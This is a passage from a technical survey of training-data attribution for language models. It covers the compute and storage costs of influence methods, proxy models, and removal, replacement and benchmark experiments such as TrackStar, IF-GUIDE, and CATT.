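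A method's success at selecting useful training examples is equally weak evidence that it can predict how a model would change if trained on different subsets. Dagli and colleagues used several methods to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 language tasks, then fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on each selection. The average score was 49.7 for STRIDE and 49.5 for TF-IDF, a keyword-matching formula, compared with 43.0 for random selection. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of training on different subsets, and on the same data it was 0.19 for STRIDE but only 0.03 for TF-IDF.

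## What attribution costs at the scale of a pretraining corpus

Keyword matching needs only the words of a document. Influence methods also need its gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. Doing this for a whole corpus takes at least as much arithmetic as training on every document once. The work of tracing a task to its training data has six parts, which depend differently on the number of test examples.

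| Part | How often | What one more test example adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the curvature (the approximate Hessian) | Once per model | Nothing |
| Query gradients | Once per test example | One gradient, multiplied by the inverse Hessian |
| Document gradients | At least once per document | Nothing, or another pass through the corpus |
| Storing document gradients | Once per document, if at all | Nothing |
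| Comparing documents with queries | Once per document and query | One inner product per document |
| Retraining to check the result | Once per change to the data | Nothing, unless it gets an evidence set of its own |

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian used to be the bottleneck. Older iterative methods often take thousands of steps per product, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues avoid this by fitting EK-FAC once per model. They also apply the inverse Hessian to the query's gradient, so they need one product per query rather than one per document. Computing the document gradients then takes the most compute, apart from any retraining.

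### Recomputing, holding or storing the gradients

Suppose a corpus has $N$ documents and a test has $M$ questions. Let $G$ be the compute needed to calculate one document's gradient and $c$ the much smaller amount needed to compare that gradient with one query. Recomputing the document gradients for every question takes $NM(G+c)$. Computing each gradient once and comparing it with every question takes $NG + NMc$. Averaging the questions' gradients into a single query reduces this to $N(G+c)$, regardless of $M$.

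The mean therefore saves the most when each question would otherwise need its own pass through the corpus. For a test of 1,000 questions, it replaces 1,000 passes with one.

One of two other ways to avoid the extra passes is to hold all the query gradients in memory during a single pass. To fit more of them, Grosse and colleagues replace each matrix of query gradients with a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the approximation takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. But any query added after the pass requires another pass.

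The other way is to compress the document gradients and store them, so later questions need no new pass over the corpus. Using the mean query gradient then saves only comparisons, which take little compute. Storage is better for a developer who expects to study many tasks, while one pass with a mean gradient is enough for a single task.

### An estimate from measured running times

Coalson and colleagues report that scoring 1 billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Batching the gradients and using half precision made this about 2.5 times faster. Combining these speed-ups with a smaller proxy model, Pythia-160M, cut the time to 7.5 hours. The last column of the next table gives extrapolated times for 160 billion tokens, assuming time is proportional to the number of tokens.

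| Set-up | H100-hours for 1 billion tokens | H100-hours for 160 billion tokens (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no speed-ups | 145 | 23,200 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with speed-ups | about 58 (145 ÷ 2.5) | about 9,300 |
| Pythia-160M, with speed-ups | 7.5 | 1,200 |

One H100 would need more than two and a half years for the first row and 50 days for the last. A thousand H100s could finish the first in about a day. These figures are for a single pass with one target, so running a separate pass for each of 1,000 questions would increase the first row from 23,200 hours to 23.2 million. If time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters would take roughly 150,000 to 190,000 hours per pass without speed-ups.

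The implementation matters as much as the size of the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports 0.247 seconds per training example for a 32-billion-parameter model, including the time to compute, compress and save the gradient. At that rate, 365 million examples would take about 25,000 hours, close to the figure in the first row of the table, although this model is far larger. The comparison is rough because the hardware and example lengths may differ.

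### How TrackStar searched 160 billion tokens

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, carried out a search of this size. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, then compared each of 5,415 factual queries with every document, without discarding any documents beforehand. It processes a document's gradient in five steps:

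1. It computes the gradient of the document's loss with respect to all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few parameters with unusually large gradients don't dominate. The training optimizer has already estimated these sizes.
3. It compresses the result with random projections, described below.
4. It corrects for correlations between the compressed numbers, which serves as an approximation to the inverse Hessian.
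5. It scales the result to length 1, because long, irrelevant documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank too high.

The compression works on matrices. The researchers join the gradients of every four consecutive layers, keeping the attention and feed-forward parts separate, which gives 16 large matrices. They multiply each matrix $W$ by a small random matrix on either side:

$$P_0\, W\, P_1^{\top}$$

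Projecting $W$ from both sides shrinks it to 64 by 64, or 4,096 numbers. The 16 matrices together give 65,536 numbers per document, about one for every 120,000 parameters. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, so the compressed gradients can still be compared. Projecting from both sides also avoids a single enormous projection matrix with a column for every entry of $W$.

The correction in the fourth step would need a matrix with 4.3 billion entries if it covered all 65,536 numbers at once. Chang and colleagues correct each of the 16 blocks separately, which reduces the total to 268 million entries.

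The finished index takes up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per document. The average document has about 440 tokens, so the index is more than a hundred times the size of the text it describes. At this size, storing more numbers per document had almost stopped improving results for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. It still improved results for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the researchers stopped there because of memory limits.

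With the index in place, additional questions cost little. Comparing all 5,415 queries with all the documents takes about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, computing the document gradients takes about $7.7 \times 10^{21}$, some 30,000 times as many. (Both figures are arithmetic from the sizes above, and reading 87 terabytes from disk takes time too.)

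TrackStar can also rank documents for a whole task by comparing each one with the average of the processed queries. Because of the scaling in the fifth step, these scores don't estimate the change in average loss.

In the factual experiments, the correction in the fourth step also used the test queries' own gradients to reduce the weight of about 1,000 directions that many queries shared. This was meant to stop documents from ranking highly just because they resembled the question template. For a whole task, the shared directions may include the ability itself, so reducing their weight could remove part of what the search is meant to find. Chang and colleagues left out this adjustment for their arithmetic and common-sense tasks, partly because choosing how many directions to suppress is subjective.

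Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model to check the rankings would have taken too much compute, so the researchers instead trained it for one more step on a single retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. This takes far less compute, but it tests the effect of adding a document to a finished model, not of removing it from the corpus.

A whole-task evidence set also reduces the compute needed for proper retraining. Testing a separate set for each of 1,000 questions takes 1,000 training runs, while testing one set for the whole task takes a single run, plus controls and repeats. Evaluating the retrained model on more questions takes almost no compute by comparison.

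### Making the index smaller

*LoRIF* (2026) compresses further by approximating a projected gradient matrix like TrackStar's as a product of thin matrices. Storing a $d_1$ by $d_2$ matrix then takes $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$, where $c$ is the rank of the approximation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses the method with $c=1$, reports that this takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, and that LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters. In LoRIF's own tests, using extra storage for a larger projected matrix worked better than using it for a higher rank.

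The one-bit method keeps only the sign of each projected number, plus one scale factor per weight matrix. The next table compares it with TrackStar for a corpus the size of C4.

| Stored gradient | Per document | 365 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, uncompressed | 62.4 GB | about 23 million TB (arithmetic) |
| 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar | about 240 KB | 87 TB |
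| 32-billion-parameter model, one-bit | 115.6 KB | about 42 TB (arithmetic) |

The one-bit method also needs a correction matrix of about a gigabyte for each of the model's weight matrices, but this total doesn't grow with the corpus.

For short documents, it can be more efficient not to form the gradient matrix. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of products of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, can store these vectors and use them to compute exact inner products between gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the vectors take less space than the matrix if the document has fewer than 2,048 tokens. But every token of one text must then be compared with every token of the other, so the library estimates how efficient both methods would be for each layer and uses the more efficient one.

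### The cost of scoring whole sets

Finding an evidence set requires scoring both individual documents and many candidate sets. Min and colleagues measured the computation for each kind of scoring separately, for GRASP, their method that penalizes overlap, and for three alternatives. One alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, replays a training run to estimate each document's average contribution across many possible training sets.

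| Method | Time to build | Numbers stored per document | Time to score 100,000 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 0.27 days | 384 | 5.08 s |
| TracIn | 2.2 days | 1 | 0.086 s |
| TRAK | 2.2 days | 640 | 159.8 s |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 10.0 days | 1 | 0.086 s |

GRASP is quick to build because its last-layer summaries need only a forward pass. But much of its eightfold speed advantage arises because the comparison ran TracIn and TRAK on the data at five checkpoints. If their running time is proportional to the number of checkpoints, a single checkpoint would take about 0.44 days.

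TracIn scores subsets faster than GRASP because it only adds up one stored score per document. TRAK's predictions are also sums of individual scores, so for a fixed target they could in principle be just as fast once the scores are saved. GRASP takes 5 seconds because it also estimates overlap, which the other two don't. At about 50 microseconds per subset, a search could try a million candidates in under a minute.

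The building times are for a model with 50 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of text. If building time grows in proportion to both, GRASP would take about 690 days on the same hardware for a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens. Calibrating its weights also requires results from models trained on different subsets of the data, and training those models takes a lot of compute at that scale.

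### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes the quantities that make up each document's gradient, then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves a compressed version during training. For each layer, it compresses the inputs and the output gradients with small random matrices, then multiplies the two results together. It estimates the curvature from the same compressed numbers, so it doesn't need a second pass over the data.

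Nautiyal measured how much time attribution adds to fine-tuning Pythia models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. With 1 billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6 percent to training time. The fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7 percent, and its default configuration, which uses a separate pass for the curvature, added 148 percent. With 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3 percent and LogIX's fastest configuration added 27.0 percent. Nautiyal could not explain why the overhead grew, and the two experiments used different numerical precision.

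The saving didn't reduce accuracy in the one setting where Nautiyal could measure it well. On a small transformer, the LDS was 0.641 for Traceprop and 0.639 for the best version of LogIX. On a sentiment task with a 160-million-parameter model, noise hid any difference between methods. Neither tool was better at finding planted backdoors or wrong labels than simpler baselines such as gradient size.

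None of this establishes how much overhead the approach would add to pretraining. The timed runs lasted only 200 steps, and without LoRA the software records only the average gradient of each batch, so the documents within a batch can't be told apart. Most gradients recorded during pretraining would also come from an unfinished model, and a document's gradient early in training may be a poor guide to its influence on the final model. The approach can't be used on models already trained without it.

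### Filtering by shared words

The simplest way to reduce the number of gradients is to discard most of the corpus first. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF to keep the 10,000 sequences that best matched the words of each query. For a corpus of 365 million documents, that would cut the number of gradients per query by a factor of 36,500. Filtering separately for each of 100 questions would still require at most a million gradients.

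But the filter finds influential documents only if they share words with the question. Grosse and colleagues warn that it biases the results and can hide more abstract kinds of generalisation, so they also developed query batching. The risk is greater for a whole task, because a document that teaches a general procedure may share few words with any one question. A word filter could easily discard a document like the JavaScript function that ranked highly for questions about slopes.

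Chang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the problem. One training step on a document that BM25 retrieved from C4 raised the probability of the correct fact by 0.83 percentage points on average, compared with 2.11 points for TrackStar's documents. But these averages cover only the top ten documents for each query, and a filter is adequate as long as the most influential documents are somewhere among the 10,000 it keeps. Word overlap may be good enough for facts, because the relevant text usually includes the name of the person or place.

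A researcher can estimate how much evidence a filter discarded by computing influence scores for a random sample of the documents it removed. If many of them score above the cut-off for the evidence set, the filter was too narrow. A small sample could still miss a few decisive documents.

Searching only a random sample of the corpus avoids the bias towards shared words, but it can leave out most of an evidence set. If a hundred pages contain the same information, a 1 percent sample will include one of them on average, and deleting only that page would have little effect.

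### Using a smaller model as a proxy

A proxy model reduces the compute needed for each gradient while keeping every document in the search. Coalson and colleagues tested proxies by using one model to choose toxic tokens and training another to avoid them. On their toxicity scale of 0 to 1, using a proxy instead of the target model changed the result by at most 0.044. That is a sizeable share of the toxicity left after the method was applied, which was between 0.10 and 0.14, though they call such differences minimal. Larger proxies were not consistently better than smaller ones. Small models can also recognise toxic language relatively easily, but they may not so easily recognise the documents behind an ability they lack.

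In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) studied more varied tasks, training language models of several sizes on ten training sets and comparing their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally responded to the choice of training data much like models with 760 million, with 175 times less compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable proxies on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. On individual questions, agreement was also weaker for SQuAD than for some other tests, which is a further reason to prefer a whole-task target when using a proxy.

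Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target had an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The proxies' scores were nearly as accurate as the target's, but the target's own scores were not very accurate. For language models, they tested data selection instead, and the benefit began to fall when the proxy's compute was reduced to about a quarter of the large model's, a much smaller reduction than a factor of 175.

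Small training runs can also misidentify which data is better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 recipes for building a training set, once with a 125-million-parameter model and again with a 1-billion-parameter model whose training settings were tuned for each recipe. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed severely. In one comparison, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed the order of a dataset and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

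Their explanation uses a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the training loss, $\bar g$ the gradient of the average test loss and $H_F$ the Hessian of that test loss, the test loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\bar g^{\top} g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H_F\, g$$

The first term measures how well training on the data moves the model in the direction the test requires. The second depends on curvature and can reverse the order of two datasets when the learning rate is large enough. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small model with a tiny learning rate, which raised the rank correlation with the large model's results to above 0.95.

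This remedy may be less suitable for evidence sets. The first term adds up over documents, while the second contains the interactions between them, including redundancy. A tiny learning rate suppresses the second term and the instability it causes. A proxy trained this way could rank whole datasets correctly but underestimate the combined effect of many similar documents.

The two papers are less contradictory than they seem. Khaddaj and colleagues compared sources as different as Wikipedia and general web text, while Wang and colleagues included recipes that differed only in filtering or deduplication. Small differences are easier to reverse, and removing an evidence set usually changes far less of the corpus than switching to another source. Neither paper tests whether the same documents rank highly for small and large language models. Ruis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between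 two models' scores for the same questions, which suggests that the rankings may differ. Chang and colleagues likewise found that larger models' top-ranked documents were more likely to state the fact in question.

A developer can reduce the risk by using the proxy only to pick a long list of candidate documents, then scoring those with the target model. At the rate Coalson and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-1B without speed-ups, scoring a million C4 documents would take about 64 H100-hours, compared with 23,200 for the full corpus. Rescoring corrects the order within the list but can't recover documents the proxy left out, so the developer should also score a random sample of the remaining documents.

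## Testing an evidence set by removing, replacing or adding it

A search returns a set of documents and a prediction of how much they matter. To check the prediction, a developer has to change the training data and train a model. She can remove the set from the corpus, replace it with other text, or train further on it. These experiments measure different things, so a set can have a large effect in one and none in another.

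### What each change can show

Removing a set $S$ and retraining measures its leave-group-out effect. If the loss on the task rises clearly, the model's performance depended on the set, given the rest of the corpus. A set that is essential in a small corpus could be superfluous in a large one.

Removing documents also changes how the model trains on the rest. If a developer deletes a tenth of the corpus and makes the same number of passes over what remains, the model trains for a tenth fewer steps. If she keeps the number of steps the same, the model sees the remaining documents more often. Either difference could change the loss, whatever the deleted documents contained.

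Replacement avoids this problem. The developer swaps $S$ for a set $R$ with the same number of tokens and measures

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S+R}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

The result depends on the replacement text $R$ as well as on $S$, so Matlin and colleagues treat $R$ and the training budget as part of the claim. The most neutral replacement is usually a random sample of unused text from the same sources as the corpus.

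Further training on the set tests whether it can raise performance, but not whether it did so during the original training. A newly written arithmetic textbook might greatly improve a finished model that had never seen it. Conversely, documents that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it.

### Why a null result does not prove irrelevance

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus state the same fact, and a search finds 100 of them. Suppose also that the loss on a question about the fact is $3e^{-n/100}$ when $n$ of the documents are in the training data. (The formula is invented, but the loss on a fact does tend to level off as copies accumulate.)

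| Documents stating the fact | Loss on the question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 900 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 3.00 |

Removing the 100 documents raises the loss by less than 0.001, far too little to detect. But these documents are just as informative as the other 900. If they had been the only ones in the corpus, removing them would have raised the loss from 1.10 to 3.00. So the null result shows only that these 100 documents were redundant given the other 900.

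A developer who suspects redundancy can look for more documents that state the fact and remove them in growing numbers. She may have to remove many, since in this example removing half of the 1,000 documents still raises the loss by only 0.02. She can also remove all 1,000 and then put the original 100 back, which here would lower the loss by 1.90. This measures the effect of the set when no other documents state the fact, rather than when 900 others do.

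Noise can also hide an effect. If two training runs on identical data typically differ by 0.05 in loss, an experiment with one run per condition can't detect an effect of 0.03. A null result is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the effect, such as "removing this set raises the loss by less than 0.1", than as a claim that the set has none.

### Controls

Suppose a developer removes an evidence set for arithmetic and the model's score falls by 10 points. To interpret the fall, she needs to know how the score would have changed if she had removed other data instead. The figures below are invented.

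| Set removed (equal numbers of tokens) | Arithmetic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 70 |
| Random documents | 62 | 70 |
| Random documents about mathematics | 60 | 70 |
| Documents that share the most words with the test | 56 | 69 |
| Evidence set | 52 | 69 |

The random set shows the effect of having less data. The topic-matched set shows the effect of having less mathematics of any kind, and the evidence set accounts for 8 points beyond that. The word-overlap set, which a formula such as BM25 can find with very little compute, accounts for 6 of the 10 points. If it had accounted for all 10, the developer would have gained nothing by computing gradients for the whole corpus.

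The control sets should contain as many tokens as the evidence set, because sets with the same number of documents can contain very different amounts of text. A topic-matched set should also come from similar sources. Otherwise, comparing textbook pages with forum posts about mathematics might only show that textbooks are better written.

The reading score is a check for off-target damage, meaning loss of ability on anything other than the task. If reading had also fallen by 10 points, the set would probably have contained generally useful text rather than evidence specific to arithmetic. Matlin and colleagues recommend measuring related abilities, safety and general language modelling, and deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable. A developer who sets the limits after seeing the results can easily choose ones that the model meets.

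Each condition also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is about 0.6 points. Min and colleagues used several seeds per condition in part of their test of GRASP.

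The developer should measure the effect on test examples that she didn't use in the search. Matlin and colleagues also recommend testing on formats that the search didn't use. If removing a set lowers the score on multiple-choice arithmetic but not on word problems, the set may have contained evidence about the multiple-choice format rather than about arithmetic.

### Removing the documents behind toxic language

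Coalson and colleagues ran a removal experiment with a whole-task target when they developed IF-GUIDE. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They wanted to find and remove the documents that made the model produce toxic text.

They first tried using the model's own toxic completions as queries, but these were too rare and too similar to one another. They then used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings with known continuations, and kept the examples whose continuations a classifier rated as toxic. They averaged the gradients of these examples into a single query gradient and used EK-FAC to estimate each training document's influence on this combined query. Then they removed the 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of documents with the highest influence and retrained the model from scratch.

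They measured toxicity on prompts they hadn't used in the search. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 short continuations, and a classifier scored each one from 0 to 1. The two measures were the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more.

| Documents removed | Change in toxicity | Change in perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
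| Up to 10% | Down by at most 10% | | |
| 50% | Down by 33% | 21% worse | 13% worse |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The accuracy figure comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing half the corpus made the model somewhat less toxic but also noticeably worse at language in general.

Removing any half of the corpus would probably have caused some of that damage. The main results don't include a figure for removing a random half, so they don't show how much of either change came from the choice of documents.

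The corpus clearly did contain identifiable text that made the model more toxic, and ranking whole documents by influence missed much of it. In a separate comparison, Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace every document that contained a banned word, and the average highest toxicity score fell from 0.557 to 0.413, or 26 percent. When they replaced the documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, the score fell by 39 percent. Perplexity improved slightly both times. These two filters may have taken out a different amount of text than the influence method did, and the classifier had an advantage because it also scored the model's output.

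Coalson and colleagues concluded that whole documents were too coarse a unit. A document of several thousand tokens may contain only one abusive sentence, in which case the document's score depends mostly on harmless words, and deleting the document also deletes useful text.

### Penalising tokens instead of removing documents

The full IF-GUIDE method works with tokens. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so the gradient and the influence score also split into one part per token. The method selects tokens as follows:

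1. It scores each token by its influence on toxic text minus its influence on non-toxic text, which is the contrast-set subtraction described earlier.
2. It marks tokens that score above the 99th percentile.
3. It ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, so that isolated high scores in harmless documents count for little.
4. It goes down this ranking and selects marked tokens and their immediate neighbours, until it has chosen 2 percent of all tokens.

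The method then trains a new model with a modified loss. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a document and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token at position $j$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on the remaining tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probabilities of the selected tokens. Coalson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. The next table compares the average highest toxicity score under ordinary training and under this method.

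| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 → 0.101 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 0.450 → 0.433 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 → 0.135 | 20.8 → 21.9 | 0.476 → 0.462 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 → 0.118 | 18.7 → 22.2 | 0.509 → 0.464 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 → 0.127 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 0.507 → 0.445 |

Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 5.5 in every model. The method also reduced subtler forms, such as stereotypes. With Pythia-1B, the average highest score from a classifier trained to detect these was 0.245, compared with 0.548 after ordinary training. But off-target damage grew with model size, and for Llama-3.2-1B perplexity rose by 29 percent. Coalson and colleagues blame the small amount of training data and expect less damage in realistic training runs. When they applied the penalty only while fine-tuning an existing model, toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 5 and perplexity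 rose by no more than 0.5 percent.

These results suggest that IF-GUIDE is a promising way to reduce toxicity. They are much weaker evidence about whether the selected tokens caused the original model's toxicity, because penalising a token is different from removing it. Ordinary training gives each token's loss a weight of 1. Removing the token from the loss changes that weight to 0, while the penalty changes it to −1.

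The toy corpus of 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how much this matters. With all four numbers at full weight, the trained guess is 3. With the 6 removed, it is 2. With a weight of −1 on the 6, the loss is lowest where

$$(\theta-1)+(\theta-2)+(\theta-3)-(\theta-6)=0$$

which gives a guess of 0. This is lower than every number in the corpus, so no amount of removal could have produced it. The influence formula would predict a shift of −0.75 for removal and exactly twice that for the penalty, but the actual shifts are −1 and −3.

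A penalised language model can likewise become less toxic than one that never saw the selected tokens, because it learns to avoid certain words even in contexts where it would have picked them up from other documents. Coalson and colleagues chose the penalty because a model can still learn from any toxic text that remains after the tokens are removed.

One of their experiments suggests that the penalised model has learned to avoid toxic text rather than failed to learn it. They found the direction in Pythia-1B's final-layer activations that separates toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. In the ordinary model, pushing the activations in this direction made the output more toxic. In the penalised model, the same push had no effect, but pushing the opposite way raised toxicity to the maximum score of 1. They interpret the direction as one that actively suppresses toxicity. A model trained without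 toxic text would have no obvious reason to develop it.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the method has found a general property of toxic training data. Matlin and colleagues point out that the tests with different model sizes reused the same token positions in the same text. Researchers could next describe what the selected tokens have in common and check whether penalising similar tokens in a new corpus works as well.

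### Changing selected data in the middle of pretraining

Retraining a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, but an experiment can be much shorter if the ability being studied appears at a known point in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used this approach to study induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

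Their target was one attention head's contribution to copying the right token, averaged over random sequences that repeat themselves. This target covers a whole task, but it measures something inside the model instead of the test loss. They computed influence using only the head's own parameters, and scored every training sequence in the period when such heads form. They then deleted or duplicated up to 10 percent of the sequences when training Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They deleted a sequence by ignoring its gradient, and kept the data order and random seeds of the original Pythia runs.

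Deleting the high-influence sequences delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating equal numbers of random sequences had almost no effect. The same pattern held for heads that attend to the previous token.

The selected sequences affected how quickly the heads formed, but probably not whether they formed at all. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether Chen and colleagues deleted the sequences or duplicated them. In the smallest model, the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the sequences in the period. The researchers describe the deleted sequences as necessary for the heads to develop, which is too strong given these results.

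The result of a removal test can thus depend on when the developer measures it. A measurement taken while the heads are forming would show a large effect, but one taken much later might show none. Reporting scores at several checkpoints avoids mistaking a delay for a permanent loss.

A replacement experiment helps to explain why the models caught up. Chen and colleagues replaced the high-influence sequences from training steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence sequences from earlier or later in training. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. Useful sequences were spread evenly over training and could replace one another, so a model that missed some would soon be trained on others.

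Chen and colleagues also tested added data that can't have been the original cause, because it wasn't in the original corpus. They had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential sequences for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text strengthened the induction heads in all four sizes of model by 10 to 16 percent at the end of the test period. The largest model gained 10 percent from text based on the smallest model's sequences, but only 3 percent from text based on its own. The gains show that a certain kind of pattern is enough to speed up the heads' development, which supports the explanation for why the real sequences mattered.

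A narrow check for off-target damage was reassuring. In three of the models, adding data didn't measurably change the loss on Wikipedia text or the ability to recall facts. But the ability to use context improved when the induction heads became stronger and declined when they became weaker. Chen and colleagues see this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context. The same sequences could instead have improved the heads and the use of context separately, a possibility they acknowledge in general terms.

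### A benchmark with known answers

In an ordinary corpus, nobody knows the true evidence set, so a failed removal test might mean either that the search missed the right documents or that no small set exists. CATT, the benchmark introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoids this ambiguity by using fictitious facts, which a model can learn only from the documents its developers wrote for the benchmark.

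One of its two tasks teaches new functions that always return the same value, and the other teaches rules for sorting objects into queues, for example by whether a vehicle has stalled. The developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on different versions of these datasets. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether the data included distractors, which are documents worded like the test questions but about something else. If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks among its top $N$.

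On the function task with 50 facts, going from 1 to 50 documents per fact cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. With 50 facts and no distractors, random guessing gives a recall of 0.02 however many documents each fact has, so a lower chance level doesn't explain these drops. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the function names appear in both the questions and the documents.

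The benchmark's developers attribute much of the failure to averaging scores over all tokens. Suppose a document has 200 tokens, of which 3 state the fact and score 5 each, while the others have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 3 useful tokens raise the document's average by 0.075, but the average has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the document hardly stands out. Averaging only the 10 highest token scores gives about 3.0 for this document and 2.1 for one without useful tokens.

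This remedy works only if the useful tokens get high scores in the first place, and often they don't. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-\log p$. The benchmark's developers replace it, for the purpose of computing gradients, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) \;=\; (1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)$$

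A well-trained model may predict the token that states the fact with probability $p = 0.99$. The factor $1-p$ then reduces that token's gradient a hundredfold, while the gradients of unpredictable and irrelevant words stay large. Using log-odds removes this factor.

The next table shows how the two changes affect the simplest method, which takes the inner product of the document's and the question's gradients. Each fact had 50 documents, with distractors.

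| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The original method did no better than guessing, but with both changes it found every document. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The gradients therefore still contained the information despite the redundancy, but the usual way of adding it up had hidden it.

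High recall on invented facts doesn't guarantee that removing the documents will change a model's answers in a less artificial dataset. So the benchmark's developers also removed top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset, FTRACE-TREX, and retrained the model with eight seeds. At the largest number of removals, accuracy dropped by 40 percent when TRAK used log-odds, compared with 8 percent without it. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and counting only the top tokens increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss to log-odds.

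These results concern single facts and one-token answers in fine-tuned models. An ability such as reading comprehension may depend on structure spread over a whole document, so keeping only ten tokens could discard much of the evidence.

### No method wins throughout

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods and simpler alternatives on several practical tasks. No method was best on every task.

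To test methods of choosing pretraining data, they took a one-billion-parameter model at two points in its training and trained it for a further 200 steps on text chosen by each method. At the later point, the average score on seven tests was 49.8 with random text, 50.3 with text chosen by either BM25 or gradient similarity, and 50.6 with text chosen by a classifier for educational content. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by no more than 0.1, so these small differences are probably real. Gradient similarity took about eleven times as much compute as BM25 and did no better.

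Models fine-tuned on data chosen by gradient similarity scored below the random-selection average on all three target tasks. On MMLU, gradient similarity led to a score of 58.4, while three random selections led to scores between 59.4 and 60.9. Choosing data by comparing the model's internal representations of texts, without using gradients, led to a score of 62.4.

Attribution methods outperformed BM25, which matches words, at tracing facts after Jiao and colleagues made word matching harder. They changed some of the facts in the training data, for example by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google", so the examples that taught the model a wrong answer no longer contained the right one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, BM25's top 50 then included 31 percent of the relevant examples, compared with 63 percent for gradient similarity, and comparing representations did as well as gradient similarity.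 BM25 had often done better in earlier benchmarks without this change. So whether an attribution method beats word matching depends partly on how many words the test questions share with the evidence.

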